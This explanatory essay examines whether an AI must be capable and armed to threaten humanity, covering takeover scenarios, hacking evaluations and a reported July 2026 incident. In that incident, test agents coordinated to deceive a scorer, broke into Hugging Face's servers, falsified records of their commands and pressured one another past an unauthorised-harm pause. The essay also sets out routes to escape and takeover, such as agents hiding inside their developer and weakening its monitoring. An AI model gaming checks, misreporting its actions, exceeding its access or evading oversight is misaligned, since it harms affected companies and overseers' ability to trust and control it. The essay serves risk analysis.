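# Does an AI Need Weapons to Threaten Humanity? Capability, Arms and Military Access in Takeover Scenarios

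## What does it mean to say an AI must be both capable and armed?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which an AI system, or several acting together, gains irreversible control over human society. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces the idea to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that intelligent machines would eventually take control. Films such as *The Terminator* later popularized the idea of machines that are both intelligent and armed.

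A common view is that an AI could threaten humanity only if it were highly capable and also controlled powerful weapons. If that is right, people can stay safe by keeping weapons away from capable systems, and the most important decisions belong to defence ministries. If it is wrong, a capable AI could be a threat even if nobody armed it, or a much less capable one could be a threat because somebody did.

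### The terms

Capability is how well a system performs tasks such as planning, hacking, persuading or designing, regardless of what people give it access to. An AI is armed if it can direct lethal force. People could give it weapons, it could seize or build them, or it could get people to fight on its behalf by persuading, paying or deceiving them.

Military access is narrower than being armed. It means that people have given an AI authority or a technical connection that lets it direct weapons, forces or the decisions behind them. An AI that hired a militia would be armed but would not have military access. This access works through command and control, which consists of the people, procedures and networks that carry orders to armed forces.

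An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The software inside may be a narrow AI, built for one kind of task, such as recognising a vehicle in a drone's camera image. That software may help to kill people, but it cannot make even a simple plan. A general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, can take on many tasks, including planning and analysis.

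A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Most writers include misalignment in what they mean by takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes AI takeover as the risk that advanced AI is misaligned and able to overpower humanity. It separately lists the risk of a human takeover by whoever controls the strongest systems, and the risk from new destructive technologies such as bioweapons and drone swarms. Harm on the scale of millions of deaths or more counts as a catastrophe whether or not anyone ends up in control.

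### Four claims in one sentence

"An AI must be both capable and armed" can express at least four claims, and a person may hold one without the others:

a) An AI needs weapons at the start, before it makes any attempt on power.

b) An AI needs weapons by the end, however it came by them.

c) The weapons it ends up with must be the most powerful in the world.

d) Weapons alone won't do, and the AI needs high capability as well.

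In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala describes what he calls the classic takeover, in which an AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers, improves itself rapidly, escapes to the internet, secretly gathers influence and resources, and then strikes. The AI has no weapons when it escapes, but by the time it strikes it must have something that serves the same purpose. If this is possible, withholding weapons from AI systems is not enough to rule out a takeover. Holden Karnofsky has also argued that capable systems could begin unarmed and still defeat humanity. The scenario is still consistent with the claim that an AI needs weapons by the end.

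The claim that an AI needs arms by the end of a takeover has a different problem. It is close to true by definition, so it gives little guidance about what to guard. Borrowed force counts as force, so any ruler whose orders soldiers and police carry out is armed, and lasting control over billions of people without any means of coercion is difficult to picture. Another of Sotala's scenarios is a borderline case. Corporations, governments and individuals keep handing over functions because the AIs do the work well and profitably, until the AIs make all the decisions without anyone having fired a shot. Whether those AIs are armed depends on whether people also handed over the army, or whether dependence on the AIs could by itself do what force usually does.

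Whether an AI has the most powerful weapons in the world depends on what its rivals have. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since domination may require safety from every present and future attack. An AI could reach such a position by building up its own arsenal or, just as well, by disabling everyone else's.

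### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

A necessary condition must hold for an outcome to happen, while a sufficient condition guarantees the outcome. Oxygen is necessary for an ordinary fire but not sufficient, because the fire also needs fuel and heat. The word "only" in the common view means that capability and arms are each necessary for a threat, not that together they are sufficient. Someone who holds this view can still think that a capable, armed AI would be harmless if its aims were good and its operators careful.

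With two conditions there are four combinations.

| | Not armed | Armed |
|---|---|---|
| Not highly capable | An email spam filter | A simple program with launch authority over a nuclear arsenal (hypothetical) |
| Highly capable | A leading general-purpose model that writes software for a company | A general-purpose model that directs a great power's armed forces (hypothetical) |

On the common view, only the combination at the bottom right threatens humanity. One convincing counterexample from the bottom left or the top right would refute it. The nuclear example adapts Sotala's point that someone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with no more than human intelligence. He has human-level ability in mind, so his point doesn't cover whether a simple program could do the same or how it would gain that authority.

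A system's place in the table can change. A capable model that writes software belongs at the bottom left. If it later broke into a weapons network or won over the people who run one, it would move to the bottom right.

"Highly capable" can also describe an AI with a narrow set of abilities. Sotala asks readers to imagine one that has only the abilities a takeover requires. It might be hopeless at most things, so it would not be a superintelligence, which usually means an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every field. He calls these abilities crucial capabilities and discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, though he says there are no doubt others. How much of each would be dangerous depends on the defences against it, so a general intelligence test can't show where the line between the table's two rows falls.

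### Two ways the conditions might combine

Suppose we could score a system's capability, C, and its arms, A, each from 0 to 10.

The common view fits a model with two fixed thresholds. A system is a threat if C and A are both at least 7, and otherwise it is not. A system with C = 10 and A = 2 is harmless and would stay harmless however capable it became. Policy would only need to keep one of the two scores below 7.

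In the rival model, more capability can make up for fewer arms, and vice versa. A system is a threat if C + A reaches some total T, which depends on the outcome in question and the resistance the system meets. If T is 12, the system that scored 10 and 2 is now a threat, and so is a less capable but better-armed one with C = 4 and A = 8. If defenders patch their networks and guard their arsenals well enough to raise T to 14, neither of those systems is a threat, but one with C = 7 and A = 7 still is. For a less demanding outcome, T might be 10, and a system with C = 2 and A = 9 would be a threat.

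Another version multiplies the scores for capability (C) and arms (A). A system with C = 10 and A = 2 scores 20, one with C = 4 and A = 8 scores 32, and one with C = 10 and A = 0 scores 0. High capability can therefore make up for having few arms but not for having none, which roughly fits the view that an AI needs some arms by the end, but not many.

All of these models are illustrations, since the scores have no unit and nobody has measured the thresholds. The models also treat C and A as separate quantities, when the main worry about capable systems is that they might use C to obtain A. Still, each model has some support in the literature. Sotala's point that the dangerous level of a biological capability depends on the world's biological defences supports a total that varies with resistance. A pair of thresholds resembles what Vold and Harris propose about what could set off an intelligence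 explosion, a rapid cycle of self-improvement that ends in superintelligence. They suggest that a narrow AI might do it if it were well above human level in some relevant domain and also had enough capacity to modify the real world. AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind mastered chess and Go, meets neither condition. But a capacity to modify the real world is much broader than possession of a weapon, since money or a laboratory might also supply it.

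### Domination, extinction and catastrophe

The advantage an AI would need depends on the outcome in question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the term decisive strategic advantage for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Sotala defined a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, as a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He used "catastrophic risk" to mean a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and cause ten million or more deaths.

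An AI with only a major advantage could not rule the world, but it might still try. In what Sotala calls the wars of the desperate AIs, many developers build systems that are misaligned and not yet enormously capable. Each system has a poor chance against humanity, and a worse one if it waits and a stronger rival moves first. So the systems act early, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. An AI might therefore attempt a takeover when it is far less capable than it would need to be to succeed. Sotala adds that a catastrophe could weaken institutions and coordination so much that the next out-of-control system does more harm than it otherwise would.

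Weapons that could easily cause a catastrophe may not be enough to cause human extinction, which requires everyone to die. Vold and Harris use nuclear war as an example. The world's existing arsenals could kill on an unprecedented scale, but experts think their use is relatively unlikely to cause human extinction. The explosions would be unlikely to kill everyone directly. If extinction followed, it would more probably happen over years, as land became uninhabitable and essential resources became scarce.

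Takeover need not involve killing everyone, or in principle anyone, but it has to last, so the AI must be able to defeat every later attempt to remove it. These thresholds cannot be ranked from lowest to highest, because an AI with the means to kill everyone might be unable to govern a single town, and another might govern the world without those means. Control can also be lost in part. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) analyses the degrees of loss of control over AI to help policymakers prepare for it.

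The claim that an AI needs the most powerful weapons in the world is most plausible for a takeover by force against hostile nuclear states. It seems false for causing a catastrophe, since one nuclear power's arsenal would be enough, even if it weren't the largest.

### The case for the claim

The best argument that capability without arms is harmless comes from two computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan, who were not writing about weapons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that talk of superintelligence conflates capability with power. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from AI Snake Oil, their newsletter at the time, defines capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, which is intrinsic to the system. It defines power as the ability to modify the environment, which depends on how people design the system's surroundings. For example, writing excellent code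 is a capability, while permission to run that code on a bank's servers is power.

For AI progress to end in disaster, then, rising capability must first turn into power, and that power must then turn into a loss of human control. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, people who fear superintelligence despair of blocking the first step, so they focus on alignment to keep very powerful systems from acting against human interests. Kapoor and Narayanan would block the first step with ordinary engineering methods: giving each system access only to what its task requires, auditing it before and during use, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that halt operations when something crosses a preset limit. In a later guide on the newsletter, which they renamed AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its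 own design.

Command of weapons is one of the clearest forms of power. If AI systems hold only the power that people grant them, a brilliant system without arms remains a tool, and the common view that an AI must be both capable and armed to threaten humanity is nearly right. The argument also partly covers indirect routes to arms, such as persuading soldiers to serve the system. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and a system without that advantage will struggle to win soldiers over.

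The argument is weakest where it relies on the word "choose". They write that people can choose to keep AI a tool at any level of capability, and that businesses have strong incentives, which regulation can reinforce, not to deploy it without adequate oversight. Those incentives apply to companies with customers and liabilities. Their paper leaves military AI aside, and an armed force that fears a faster enemy may weigh oversight differently. They also conceded in May 2026 that an attacker need not wait for organisations to slowly adopt AI, so the delays that slow its economic effects do not protect against deliberate misuse.

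### The case against it

Opponents reply that a sufficiently capable system would not wait for people to grant it power. *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, agrees that monitoring and access limits are valuable while AI is close to human level, but expects them to fail some way beyond it. It compares ordinary computer security with espionage. Ordinary security works because defenders know for certain who some of their friends are, attackers spend less on any one victim than a state would, and a legal order backs the defenders throughout. An intelligence service cannot count on any of this, so it worries a great deal about its own staff's loyalty. The paper argues that a superhuman adversary would pose the kind of problem found in espionage. It also sees no reason why skill at persuasion should stop at the human level.

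The objection also holds without break-ins. Sotala lists reasons people might set an AI free or put it in charge of a large organisation: competitive pressure, criminal or terrorist purposes, ethical conviction, misplaced confidence in its safety, and desperation. An AI could even be in control while formally confined. He imagines one that only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it. If such an AI advised a general staff instead, it would effectively be armed, even though no one had decided to arm it.

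Much of this case is theoretical, and its central step is often more assumed than shown. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the standard argument for existential risk in stages, one of which is that superhuman systems with bad goals, in the numbers likely to exist, could take control of the future from humans. How they would get past the people who have the weapons is in dispute. Vold and Harris fairly remark that arguments about unprecedented events have to be theoretical, but this leaves experts room to disagree very widely. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, cites Yann LeCun, who called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun but take the threat seriously. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

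Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. Their argument does not rely on slow progress, so slow progress would not settle it in their favour. They disagree with the AI Futures Project about whether people can still limit what an AI system can access once it is much better than they are at getting around those limits.

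## Could a capable AI that starts with no weapons gain power over people?

Writers who take AI takeover seriously doubt that limits on an AI's access would hold. They think a capable system could start with no weapons, perhaps with only an internet connection, and use its skills to gain computers, money, helpers and eventually the means to use force. They disagree about how capable it would have to be. Some imagine an intellect far beyond any human's, while others think enough copies of a system with an office worker's skills would suffice.

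### A mind far beyond any human's

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an AI with what he calls cognitive superpowers. Holden Karnofsky lists them in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. The AI could do research that leads to better AI, break into software all over the world, manipulate people, make itself or its allies rich, and plan well enough to avoid any attempt to gain power that people could detect and stop. It could also design weapons that are quick and cheap to build but strong enough to defeat human armies.

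An AI with the abilities on this list would not need anyone else's weapons. But assuming it has these abilities comes close to assuming the conclusion, since a system able to make weapons that defeat armies has already done the hard part of gaining power. Anyone making this argument needs to show that intelligence would give an AI these abilities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence could gain power through biology. The journalist Timothy Lee quotes them at length in a critical review, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, in his newsletter Understanding AI. Their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. They describe trees as self-replicating factories that turn air into wood, and reason that an AI that understood biochemistry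 well enough could build self-replicating factories for its own purposes and would no longer need human ones.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, another response to the book, treats this as the book's strongest part, but only if the AI meets demanding conditions. It must be smarter than any human who has ever lived, be able to do anything any human has done and carry out long-term plans, and have no particular preference that people go on living happily.

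### Several hundred million office workers

Karnofsky thinks people would be in trouble even if an AI were not superintelligent and could do only what a person can do working remotely from a computer. Whoever trained such an AI could copy it, and he estimates how many copies they could run. His figures come from Ajeya Cotra's report, usually called "biological anchors", on how much computing power it would take to train and run such a system.

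He assumes that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that one copy then uses 10^14 operations per second. The computation that trained the system could therefore run a single copy for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is as much work as 300 million copies would do in a year. Karnofsky compares this number with the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. The copies would equal 6 per cent of that population and more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces.

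The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If the developer's computers took a year to train the system, they could then run about 300 million copies. If training took four months, the computers must be three times as fast and could run over 900 million. Karnofsky regards this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to use it more efficiently, which might soon bring their number into the billions.

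Only the ratio of the two figures matters. If a copy costs ten times as much to run as he assumed, the answer falls to 30 million. He wrote in 2022, and some of his assumptions have aged:

a) *The date.* Karnofsky supposed that AI of this kind would arrive around 2036, which he called "soonish". Cotra herself now expects trouble much earlier. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, judged that leading systems would probably be able, within six months, to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside the company that built them. That is less than doing every remote job, but it is a good part of what Karnofsky needed the copies for.

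b) *A fixed running cost.* Current systems do better on hard tasks if they spend more computation on them, so there is no single cost of running a copy. If each one needed 100 times Karnofsky's figure to work at its best, 300 million copies would become 3 million. On his numbers, that is still slightly more people than the US armed forces have.

c) *One system that arrives complete.* Karnofsky pictured a first human-level system, followed by a population of copies. In practice developers have not waited for a system that can do every remote job. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps using software tools, for a single set of tests in July 2026.

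d) *Cooperation.* He asked readers to accept, for the sake of argument, that the AIs would work together against people. He gave no evidence for it, and at the time there was little to give.

The copies' obvious weakness is that people could switch off their servers. Karnofsky argues that they would therefore first need a headquarters, a property where they could safely run computers. Human allies might rent it for them, or the copies might use a company's servers while making them appear to be doing the company's work. From there they could make money, recruit more allies, develop weapons, or infiltrate computer systems so thoroughly that they could disable most of the equipment people would use against them. At some point the headquarters would be dangerous enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many fairly small countries today.

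Keeping human-level AI scarce would not necessarily help. A single escaped system could then rent or break into plenty of computing power, with few other AIs competing for it. Karnofsky describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks," a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman.

### Weapons that already exist

An AI could also gain power without any startling invention. Drones, pathogens, robots and hacking tools are all improving through ordinary engineering, and an AI might win because it was a much better strategist than the governments it faced and could use many of these tools together. It might begin as a trusted adviser to an AI company, help that company stay ahead, and gain influence over twenty years as governments and firms adopted AI-run systems for fear of falling behind. Its main task would be to keep people misinformed. Stuxnet, the malicious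 program that sabotaged Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, did something similar on a small scale when it fed false information to the technicians there.

People often compare this scenario to the European conquest of the Americas, which shows that small, well-armed forces can defeat large societies but is little evidence about whether intelligence can produce arms from nothing. As one reply in the discussion of an earlier essay by Lee on Understanding AI points out, the Europeans were not smarter than the people they conquered. They brought cannons, muskets and diseases with them, and without modern tools they would have needed decades to make guns from scratch.

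This version also partly supports the common view. If people hand the AI its weapons, they could stop it by refusing, although every major power would have to refuse.

### Entering computer systems

An AI seeking more power would most naturally start by trying to take control of other computers. For a takeover, it would have to break into well-defended systems, avoid being removed, and use those systems to affect the world outside them. Researchers know much more about the first step than about the other two.

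The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests AI models' hacking ability on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Its results were still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt.

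The AI Security Institute reported that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The Decoder describes Cooling Tower as a simulation of an industrial control system, the kind of software that runs machinery, so this result is a little closer to the physical world.

The testers made both simulations easier than most real targets. They told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, no defenders were at work, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In April the institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks without human help, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

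In July 2026, AI agents broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. Each agent receives a piece of software and a specific weakness in it, and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

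Some of the tasks were impossible. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other in a software store on OpenAI's internal network.

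Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between July 8 and July 13 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, over 90 per cent quickly took part.

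The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not to gain power or find the answers. Within hours they had found a shortcut that produced the flag for any task. But they inferred from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so this effort did not improve their scores.

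This makes Karnofsky's premise that AIs would cooperate look less arbitrary. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed parts of the work on. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so would probably make them fail their own task. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability would have managed, even with much more time. The group also wasted much effort, and agents sometimes blocked each other's work or ignored requests to stop.

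The damage was real but limited. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Between July 13 and July 19 they returned to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. The company removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

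The defenders did well, but their work does not fully explain why the attack ended. AI tools raised the alarm and helped them reconstruct events in hours rather than the usual days. By the morning of July 12, however, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that the investigators identified, had reached the end of their runs. The others stopped pursuing Hugging Face partly because they had found nothing useful about the scorer. An attacker with a long-term goal would have had more reason to continue.

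OpenAI also had earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. Karnofsky had predicted that people would see signs of trouble but might still fail to act in time. OpenAI treated these signs as ordinary security problems because those leading the response did not understand what the messages between agents meant.

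Some evidence may also be missing. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample were clearly interested in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsifications, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but people would have read the same records. The investigation covered activity only up to July 13, and Cotra says she can't rule out that agents found better methods after that.

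Even so, the attack on Hugging Face lasted only days. A takeover would probably need a much longer effort against defenders who knew about it. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) describes AI systems that can automate months-long hacking campaigns as a future development, though possibly only a few years away.

### Earning money

Each AI copy in Karnofsky's scenario might earn what a scientist, software engineer or quantitative trader earns, and together the copies might create a "virtual economy" as large as the human one. This argument treats three abilities as one. The AI has to do work that people will pay for, control the money instead of earning it for its owner, and keep spending it once people become suspicious.

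The large sums that companies now pay for AI services are evidence that AI can earn money, but that money goes to the developers. To hold money of its own, an AI would need a human ally or a false identity, and Karnofsky notes that a customer can usually rent computing power online without turning up in person. Governments could forbid AI systems to spend money, but one of Lee's readers on Understanding AI remarked that there would be extreme economic pressure against such a rule.

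However, money may matter less than the argument implies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers that OpenAI paid for, and they got into other companies' services with credentials that people had left exposed online. An AI that stays inside its developer's data centres gets its chips, electricity and repairs for free.

Income matters more to an AI that leaves, because it would have to copy itself to other computers and keep them running. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes this kind of self-replication among the abilities an AI would need to escape human control. The institute found that some of those abilities are improving in its tests. A test of whether a model can copy itself does not measure whether it could pay for those computers for a year while the police were looking for it.

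### Persuading or hiring people

An AI without a body can still get people to carry out physical tasks for it. Karnofsky suggests that it might deceive them, blackmail them, or honestly promise to treat its helpers well after it wins. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio similarly expects that an AI could learn from its conversations how best to influence people's emotions and beliefs, and could do great harm that way without robots.

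A capable AI could often get people to act for it without persuading them of anything unusual. One of Lee's readers observes that he could earn money from remote work today and use it to hire people in cities he will never visit. Another points out that many people already take instructions from software, such as warehouse workers who pack the items a system assigns them and drivers who follow map directions. Lee replies that he has trouble seeing how anyone gets from traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones to ruling the world.

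The more people an AI recruits, the harder it is to keep its plan secret. Suppose that each recruit has a 1 per cent chance of discovering the plan and telling the authorities, and that they decide independently. The chance that nobody tells is 90 per cent with 10 recruits, 37 per cent with 100, and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000. An AI could improve these odds by giving each person a harmless-looking part of the job, and a warning might not lead to action, just as OpenAI's did not in June. But however persuasive the AI is, a plan that needs a large secret workforce is much harder to carry out than one that needs a few contractors.

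The Argument notes that researchers have caught models attempting to blackmail, threaten or coerce them. These attempts don't show that models can succeed, and persuading one person to do one thing is much easier than keeping an organisation loyal for years.

In the July incident the agents put pressure on each other. Some acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and urging them to risk their own tasks for the group. According to OpenAI, when one agent paused because its next step would be unauthorised harm to a real company, another posted the word "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This matters for Karnofsky's argument because the AIs in his scenario need allies among the AIs that people rely on for protection. An AI might win over the software that monitors security cameras even if it could not win over a human guard.

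### Biological agents

Pathogens appear in many takeover scenarios because they reproduce by themselves, so the scale of the harm need not depend on how many people carry out the attack. Karnofsky mentions biological weapons among the things a hidden population of AIs might develop. Such a scenario requires an AI that can design or choose a dangerous pathogen, and a person or machine that can do the laboratory work correctly.

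Yudkowsky and Soares think the design is the hard part and that a superintelligence would solve it quickly. Lee thinks they contradict themselves. Early in their book, they argue that nobody can predict in detail what an AI will be like after training, because developers grow these systems rather than craft them. They make the same point about evolution, which might have produced something quite different from the peacock's tail if it had run again. Lee accepts this and applies it to living things in general. If living things are too complex to predict, a superintelligence would also have to run experiments, which are slow and often fail. The writer Constantin takes a similar position in *Rethinking AI*. She expects the industry to create genuine minds sooner or later, but she thinks they would have to interact with the physical world to master it.

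The AI Security Institute tests more modest abilities than either side's scenario involves. Its trends report covers how well models help people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. The report also found that developers are getting better at preventing misuse. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round the safeguards of the later of two models released six months apart, but they still found weaknesses in every system they tested.

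Good advice makes a human helper more useful, so progress here strengthens the case that an unarmed AI could do serious harm. It does not show that an AI could organise such work by itself. A pandemic might kill millions, but it would not put the AI in charge, and it might kill or drive away the people who keep the AI's servers running. To survive, the AI would first need another way to maintain them, perhaps with robots.

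### Why being clever may not be enough

Lee argues that intelligence is only one source of power. He does not dispute that AI may surpass human intelligence, and he thinks people who dismiss this as too distant are complacent. The physicists of the Manhattan Project and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park made some of the most important discoveries of the Second World War, but none of them gained much power. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman did not have to be cleverer than Enrico Fermi or Alan Turing to stay in control, because they commanded the factories, intercept stations and budgets needed to make the discoveries useful.

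He also thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from chess. Chess players start with equal forces, see the whole board and follow simple rules, so a small advantage in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, and would know much too little about what they were doing. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes the related complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence in a way that merges understanding the world with acting on it.

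In a reply to readers on Understanding AI, Lee applied this to Karnofsky's plan. His main objection was to the claim that the AIs would develop enough military technology and equipment to overpower civilisation. He imagined giving an AI a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asked what it would do with them. He argued that a large factory would need permits, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The people building the weapons would guess what they were for, and some would call the government. A remote island would have no port or airport, and someone would notice the deliveries. Many small secret workshops might make small arms, but in Lee's view a global war also takes heavy equipment, which needs larger sites.

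The most obvious reply to Lee is that AI would be fast. A reader on Understanding AI argued that even AI of ordinary human ability would work far faster than people, never tire, and soon run as millions of copies, which could pay or persuade people to do physical work for them. Speed would help with planning and software, but less with Lee's factory, where the delays come from construction, shipping and official approval. Another reply is that Lee's AI builds a secret army from nothing, when it could work through companies and governments that already have permits, factories and soldiers. This reply seems stronger to me, but it changes the argument, because the AI would then depend on what those institutions allow it to do.

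Lee also argues that people would have AI on their side. Anyone can avoid losing to a chess program by running a copy of the same program and playing its moves. If rival developers stay within a few months of each other, a rogue AI would have to outwit people advised by the second-best AI, which is much harder than outwitting people without AI help. Karnofsky answers that this balance of power fails if the AIs side with one another.

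The July incident offers some evidence for both sides. Hugging Face successfully analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. On the other side, agents running on two different OpenAI models joined the same attack. Both models came from one developer and had the same kind of task, so this is weak evidence about whether systems from rival companies would join forces against people.

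### From computer networks to physical control

Nobody has shown that an AI can turn an intrusion into lasting control over people. The agents at Hugging Face held servers and passwords, but the company regained control by rebuilding the servers and changing the passwords. This outcome is fairly typical, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists low-impact, reversible effects among the characteristic features of cyber conflict. To keep its gains after being discovered, an AI would need computers that people could not switch off, cut from the power supply or bomb.

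Cotra thinks an AI might avoid that problem by staying inside the company that built it. In her scenario, agents set up a hidden operation on the company's own computers and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They recruit newer, more capable models as the company trains them. Staff hand over more and more of their work, until the agents control the company and the development of future AI. By then governments and armed forces may depend fully on these systems, and the agents could seize what she calls hard power.

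She wrote that the July incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She had studied the transcripts closely, but this is an impression, and there is no scale to check it against. It rests mainly on how many agents there were, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their plans were and how far they went to deceive the scorer. By those standards the change in six months was large, though the agents had gained almost no control over anything physical.

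Several readers of her post pressed her on this. One listed ways an AI might defeat people, including a sudden robot coup, a biological agent and nuclear weapons, and thought most of them would not be available within six months. Another read her as predicting only the hidden operation in that time, with the takeover coming later if at all. A third asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. That is a fair question about every stage of her scenario, because each one requires people to leave open a connection they could have closed.

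Lee's position is closer to Cotra's than his review suggests. In the same exchange with his readers, he agreed that if people put AI in charge of everything, they would be in trouble when it turned against them. He wants to keep AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure, but admits that people may lack the foresight and discipline to do so. In Cotra's scenario, the AI systems advising people on that decision might also already be working against them.

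## How much force would a takeover need?

An AI that had gathered computers, money and helpers would still face people with armies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, thinks the simple view of how it could win misunderstands how conquests work. On that view, the AI starts in a laboratory with very few resources, so it can win only by becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. To do that, it would need the most powerful weapons in the world, or technology so advanced that existing weapons no longer mattered. The view also assumes that the AI wants to beat everyone at once, which is only one of several things it might want.

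### Four aims

An AI could try to destroy humanity, deter people from interfering with it, rule them, or outlast them. Outlasting people here means no longer needing anything from them, whatever happens to them afterwards.

| Aim | What force has to achieve | What the AI still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | Reach almost everyone, including isolated groups | Helpers, unless robots can finish the job |
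| Deter | Make attacking the AI cost more than leaving it alone | Electricity, chips and repairs, for as long as it runs |
| Rule | Make most people obey and defeat those who refuse | Workers, soldiers and officials, unless robots replace them |
| Outlast | Protect the AI's own machines | Nothing, once it can maintain itself |

Deterrence takes the least force. A country with a few dozen nuclear warheads can deter one with thousands, because the larger arsenal would not protect its owner's cities from the smaller one. Ruling a population takes more force, but a ruler can draw much of it from that population.

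Ruling a population can take far less force than killing everyone in it. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a 2025 reply from the Existential Risk Observatory to researchers at the American policy institute RAND, uses the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 as an example. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country then surrendered.

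The figure makes the conquest look easier than it was. It leaves out the soldiers who died in the days before the bombing, and the Dutch surrendered because a large German army was already in the country and Germany could bomb other cities too. The conquest also didn't last. The Dutch government carried on from London, and foreign armies drove the Germans out five years later. An AI that ruled the whole world would have no foreign armies to fear, but it would have to overcome all of them to reach that position.

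An AI might also pursue one aim to prepare for another. It might deter attacks while it built factories, or rule for a century before it killed anyone. In the discussion of the Observatory's reply, a defender of the piece points out that an AI with lasting control could use any method of killing and take as long as it liked.

### Small forces that conquered empires

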